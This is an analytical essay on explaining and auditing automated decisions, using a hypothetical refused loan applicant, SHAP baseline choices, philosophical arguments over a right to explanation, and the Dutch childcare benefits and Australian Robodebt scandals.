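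Popoola and Sheppard argue that outcome tests can miss unequal treatment. Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity might both get a loan, even though the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Approval rates wouldn't show this difference, but it could matter later, for instance if both applicants took on more debt and only one lost access to credit. However, Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An auditor who can run the model can test for unequal treatment more directly by raising the debts of otherwise identical applicants in both groups and comparing how far their scores fall.

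### Choosing among true explanations

Auditors also have to consider who produced the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the provider and recipient of an explanation often have opposing interests. Since many explanations of the same decision are equally valid, a provider such as a bank can pick one that suits it without saying anything false.

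Ana's case shows how much room the bank has. Suppose it uses a single approved applicant as the SHAP baseline. Each of these three applicants scores exactly 0, so the bank would approve all of them:

| Baseline applicant | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000, 42 percent, 1 year | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| €36,000, 38 percent, 1 year | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| €36,000, 42 percent, 3 years | 0 | 0 | −14 |

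The bank can attribute the entire refusal to whichever feature it chooses, and every row is a correct SHAP calculation. To avoid discussing the deduction for new employees, it could pick the first row and tell Ana that she was refused because of her income. She would have no way to know that two other charts existed.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of problem "explanation hacking" in their 2024 paper of that name about recourse. Counterfactuals give the bank the same freedom, and it could, for instance, steer Ana towards its most profitable loan. Haas and colleagues, who saw the conflict from the company's side, expected counterfactuals to appeal to car dealers and customers, who could use them to get the largest possible goodwill payment.

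A developer looking for a bug has no reason to choose a flattering chart, so the same freedom does little harm inside the development team. The harm may return when the team has to persuade someone else. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of practitioners, found that work on explaining models often aims to build trust between people in the organisation, as well as trust in the model. A team that wants its model approved has a motive to show the risk department its most flattering charts.

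Regulators could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method, the baseline and the settings before it sees any applications, so that it couldn't choose a different baseline for each applicant. The prescribed baseline might still be the wrong one for Ana's question, and the rule wouldn't protect against deliberate deception. Günther and colleagues cite several studies showing that a dishonest provider can make a model's explanations look harmless.

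### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants could try to catch a dishonest bank by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses an auditor who collects many people's decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent with one another. The paper proves that the auditor may need an impractically large number of cases, especially if the model has many features. The number also depends on how local the explanations are, meaning how large a region around the person each one describes.

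Suppose an explanation applies only to applicants who are similar to Ana on every feature, and a tenth of the population is similar to her on each one. If the features are independent, a model with three features leaves one similar applicant in 1,000. With ten features, it is one in 10 billion, so even SCHUFA's 68 million records would probably contain nobody to compare her with. Real features are related, which makes similar applicants more common than this, but a consumer group with a few hundred letters would still have little chance of finding one.

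An auditor who can submit invented applicants to the model doesn't have to wait for someone similar to apply. A thousand queries inside the region the explanation covers would show how well it describes the model there. But an auditor with that much access can also test the model directly, and so has less need for the bank's explanations.

### The access an auditor needs

| What the auditor wants to know | What the bank has to provide |
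|---|---|
| whether similar applicants get different scores | unlimited queries to the version of the model in use, with scores as well as decisions |
| whether the model makes more mistakes about one group | past decisions, repayment records and group membership |
| whether the model relies on leaked data | the training data, and when each field entered the file |
| whether letters describe decisions fairly | the explanation software, with its baseline, settings and random seed |
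| whether loan officers correct the model | a log of each recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for it |

A bank that bought its model may not have all of this itself. In the Bank of England survey, outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications, and 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of suppliers' products. The bank therefore has to secure the auditor's access in its contract with the supplier before it starts using the model.

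Auditors also often don't know which group an applicant belongs to, because many lenders don't record ethnicity. They then have to collect the information separately, with safeguards to keep it out of lending decisions, or estimate it and accept some error.

Even with complete access, an auditor can't learn whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, because the bank knows only whether its borrowers did. The error counts for the German credit data were possible only because everyone in it had received a loan. To find out how often it refuses good borrowers, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, accept some losses, and give the auditor the results.

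## The dispute over whether individuals are owed an explanation

Even if an auditor with full access confirmed that the bank's model predicts repayment well and treats every group fairly, Ana would still not know why the bank refused her. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank would then owe her anything more. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, describes a debate that focused on explanations for affected people, although some scholars objected that this neglected the public. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation has value if it changes no outcome, whether an expert's check can replace a person's own understanding, and who should bear the cost.

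### Knowing the rules in order to plan and object

Vredenburgh (2022) argues for a moral right to an explanation in *The Right to Explanation*, a philosophy paper with the same title as the 2025 legal study of Article 86. In one example, Washington, D.C., introduced a model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used the results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

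On Vredenburgh's account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and a proposed right has to pass three tests. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid. If Ana needs credit to carry out her plans, she can't opt out of credit scoring.

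A SHAP chart wouldn't satisfy this right, which Vredenburgh explicitly distinguishes from a right to counterfactuals about the model. The bank would have to describe its rule in general terms and give its reasons for having it. It might say, "We deduct ten points from people who are new to their jobs and spend over 40 percent of their income on debts, because such borrowers have defaulted more often." This would help Ana object to the rule. The bank would also have to tell her what generally helps people repay, which would help her plan.

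Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, to answer the possible objection that affected people only need evidence when something has gone wrong, and that audits can supply it. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red" on the personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that small piece of evidence to make a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and unless the employer says why it thinks the test predicts good work, they are unlikely to see that they could challenge it.

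The harder problem is cost, since a detailed, personal explanation may be too expensive to produce and a short one may be too inaccurate to use. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, which the bank can write once for everybody, and free expert help in using it.

But the argument that explanations are affordable rests partly on the claim that software can already identify the criteria behind a decision and state the weight of each, which Vredenburgh calls "both possible and cheap". SHAP is cheap to run, but its scores change with the baseline and aren't weights in the bank's formula. The argument therefore works best for models with rules that a bank can state briefly and truthfully. Vredenburgh would sometimes forbid the use of other models, chiefly in high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold something people are entitled to.

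### Recourse as a condition of planning a life

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from how people plan. Someone might take a course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a trip. A decision against them at one step can block the later steps. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42 percent of people whose driving licences the state had suspended lost their jobs, and 45 percent of those couldn't find another.

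Planning makes sense only if people can expect to recover from such setbacks. Recourse is therefore valuable even to people who never use it, just as a friend's loyalty matters before anything goes wrong. On this view, an applicant whom the bank approved also benefits from knowing that they could have acted to reverse a refusal.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano count appeals against wrong data as a form of recourse, and they draft a letter to rejected applicants that allows for them. It lists the changes that would lead to approval and tells applicants to appeal if they think their file should already show those figures. If the file is correct, they have until a stated deadline to make the changes. When even the easiest change is probably unrealistic, the letter says so, because advice that nobody could follow encourages people to blame themselves. The organisation can also count these cases,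 and a high number would suggest a problem that individual effort can't solve.

*From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that recourse is a problem of recommendation, not explanation. If the bank told Ana, "Pay €120 less a month on your debts and we will lend to you", and kept its word, she could plan without knowing about the 10-point deduction. So the argument from planning supports a right to reliable advice, and a right to an explanation only where people need one to judge or adapt that advice.

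Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also consider the objection that recourse gives more work to people who already have the least time, money and help, and that it may distract from the insecurity that makes one refusal so damaging. They reply that recourse already exists and that the wealthy have most of it, since they can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. This is a good reason to spread recourse more evenly, but a letter alone won't do that. Their proposal therefore includes fiduciaries, such as relatives or court-appointed representatives, who can act for people unable to do so themselves.

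### When the explanation changes nothing

Even if the refusal was correct and Ana has no realistic way to reduce her debts, an explanation could still matter to her as evidence that the bank treated her fairly. It may also help her make decisions that don't involve the bank. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of someone refused health insurance because of an existing illness. They can't change the illness, but they can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

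*Regulating for AI Legitimacy (2026)* argues that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightful, which requires reasons they can understand. Where an organisation can't explain every decision, the paper accepts substitutes: published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

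But one explanation is weak evidence of fairness, because Ana can't tell from her own letter whether the bank applies the same rule to other people. In the German experiment with refusal letters, even an empty reference to "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer. An explanation can give her good reason to believe the bank was fair only if someone with access to other cases has checked that the bank's letters describe its decisions truthfully. Anyone who values explanations as evidence of fairness should want audits as well.

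### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor agrees that explanations would be useful but doubts that people can have a right to them. Explaining an event partly means naming something that made a difference to it, in as much detail as the person asking needs. "Your short loan history counted against you" may be enough for an applicant who wants to plan. To judge whether the rule is fair, the applicant also needs to know why loan history counts. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or only of being well off.

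This leads to three objections:

- Nobody can reliably identify what made the difference in a sufficiently complex model.
- A machine has no reasons to give, so asking for them is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company's reasons might serve instead, but companies usually keep those hidden.
- Full explanations would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries, which makes a right to them much harder to justify.

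Taylor would instead judge automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works.

The first objection is too broad. A true general rule is hard to find for a complex model, but a single change that would have altered the decision is not. However complex its model is, the bank can enter a debt percentage of 38, run the model once and confirm that Ana would have been approved.

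The second objection overlooks the bank's own choices. The bank decides what to predict, which data to use and where to set the threshold, and Ana can reasonably ask it to defend those decisions. Its secrecy is also a poor argument against a right to an explanation, because that right would require the bank to disclose its reasons. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* also argues that a legal explanation doesn't depend on the machine having motives. But if a model learned the 10-point deduction from data, the only reason the bank can honestly give may be that the rule predicts repayment. That wouldn't tell Ana whether the rule works by penalising people without family money.

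American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s, so the burden of providing short lists of factors is clearly manageable. The fuller explanations Taylor describes might still be too burdensome. But judging by results has a drawback too, because Ana couldn't learn from a table of default rates what to change. Taylor partly concedes this drawback by leaving open how well judging by results can protect a person's autonomy.

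Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific decision and a right to a general account of the whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to get what people need. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar areas of public policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

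Rarity alone doesn't seem decisive, because rights often protect people in unusual situations that nobody can predict. If a bank wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants, an audit may reveal the 5 percent error rate without identifying the 50 people. But many of them could find the mistake in a copy of their data without an explanation, as Ana could with her paid-off loan.

The best counterexamples are cases like that of Yaojun, the hypothetical vegan patient with the blood disorder. His file was correct, so only an explanation could have shown him that the disorder was relevant. The weight Karlan and Kugelberg's argument deserves depends on how common such cases are, and there seems to be no good estimate.

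### Approving models as regulators approve medicines

Patients take some medicines that no one fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Taylor cites the philosopher Alex London, who points out that many clinical recommendations backed by strong evidence lack a good explanation. London thinks it is a mistake to demand more from every automated recommendation in medicine. Grote and Paulo (2025) also prefer expert checking, and want independent bodies to establish that a model is safe, as such bodies do for medicines.

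This division of labour is attractive because it spares affected people a task that even trained data scientists performed badly in the experiments with SHAP charts. It also has a parallel in medicine, where most patients could not evaluate a drug trial and few think the regulator wrongs them by doing it for them.

But a patient takes a medicine for their own benefit, can usually decline it, and can stop if it makes them worse. The bank uses its model for its own benefit, and Ana can't decline to be scored if she wants the loan. Researchers running a drug trial also record what happens to people who don't get the drug, whereas a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

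Medicines also come with a leaflet that lists who shouldn't take them and which side effects to report, though it may not explain how the drug works. A similar leaflet for the bank's model could list the data it uses, state that it ignores earlier jobs, and name the groups for whom it is less accurate. If Ana had spent nine years with her previous employer, she would know from this to mention it. So even if the model is treated like a medicine, she has a claim to receive some information herself, and the bank would have to write the leaflet only once.

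### Human officials are opaque too

A loan officer working without software might have given Ana no better explanation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand so much of machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A credit officer may judge an applicant by their clothes within seconds. Prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, and judges' written reasons may not mention what really influenced them. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same criticism in medicine, where human decisions are also often opaque.

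In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The team's explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide (summarised in Young, 2022).

Zerilli and colleagues still support some form of right to explanation. They object to demands for access to a model's inner workings, since nobody asks for a judge's brain states. They think a machine's decision should come with the kind of reasons a person would give, such as which factors counted and how much, and they believe that software can already provide these. But SHAP and LIME don't reliably show how much a factor counted, which is a problem for their belief, as it is for Vredenburgh's.

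A common defence of the double standard is that one model can make decisions about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that this only shows the stakes are high, and that a human decision with equal stakes deserves equal scrutiny. The reply is convincing, but it could justify stricter rules for humans just as well as looser ones for machines. It also doesn't affect the right Vredenburgh defends, which applies to any powerful institution, whether or not it uses a computer.

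Hill offers a better defence in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Human minds are opaque in similar and familiar ways, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but the general point also applies to credit scores. If a loan officer says that Ana's debts are too high, she can guess how the officer would treat someone with slightly lower debts, because she knows how people think about debt. The same explanation of an unfamiliar model's decision would let her infer much less, so the bank would have to tell her more to leave her equally well informed.

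### Who does the work

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They add that better explanations could make things worse by creating a "transparency fallacy", their term for the illusion of a remedy. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments, court review and agencies that act for users.

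The burden adds up even when each person's share is small. If 1,000 refused applicants each spend half an hour on a confusing chart, the bank has shifted 500 hours of unpaid work onto them. If 100 of them instead ask for help and an adviser spends two hours on each case, that takes 200 hours of paid work, and someone has to decide whether the bank, its customers or taxpayers will pay for it.

Free experts like those Vredenburgh proposes, or the case workers Huang and Grote want, would combine explaining with auditing. An adviser who sees a hundred refusals can notice a pattern that no single applicant could, and can still ask each person what their file leaves out. If the adviser works for Ana, she could rely on them to understand much of the decision for her. But an auditor who reports only to the bank or a regulator has no duty to find out whether the bank was wrong about her.

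### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority relied on a self-learning algorithm through most of the 2010s to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, as Cofone recounts in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*. The authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the algorithm had used applicants' nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed flagged claims weren't told why the algorithm had rated them as risky. Much of the financial damage came from a separate rule, under which parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small.

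Explanations and audits would have been good at finding different faults:

| Fault | What an explanation could have shown a family | What an audit could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| nationality raised the risk score | that they would have had a lower score as Dutch citizens | that the model used nationality, and how it affected whole groups |
| officials didn't know why the model flagged a claim | little, since the officials had no reason to pass on | that the human review had no information to work with |
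| a document was missing from the file | which document to send | how often files were incomplete, but not which families had paid |
| small gaps led to huge repayments | that the authority wanted €10,000 back over a missing €300 (invented figures) | that repayments were out of proportion in many cases |

An explanation given to the family would have revealed the use of nationality only if the authority had chosen the right kind. Recourse software would have left nationality out, because people can't easily change it. A SHAP chart that compared the family with another non-Dutch applicant would have given nationality a score of zero. The family would also have had to know that a model had flagged them. An auditor with access to the model could have found nationality by reading the list of inputs.

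But a narrow audit could have missed the repayment rule, because the rule wasn't part of the model. It might even have made the model look good, since a model that predicted the authority's records well would pass an accuracy test even if those records listed every family with a missing document as a wrongful claimant. A medicines-style approval would have the same weakness unless the approving body also examined what the records meant and what happened to people after the model flagged them. The families knew what had happened to them, and many knew that they had paid.

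Australia's Robodebt scandal shows more clearly what an explanation can do. The system spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to check whether they had claimed too much in benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed support. Vredenburgh reports that publicising this general method allowed people to correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that the explanation exposed a fault in the rules themselves, which the government "had no business applying".

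Dutch parents would have needed more than an explanation. Many could have understood the repayment rule and still lost in court, because judges upheld it for years. Outside checks didn't bring quick relief either. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the strict rule stayed in place until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court abandoned its earlier reading of the law.
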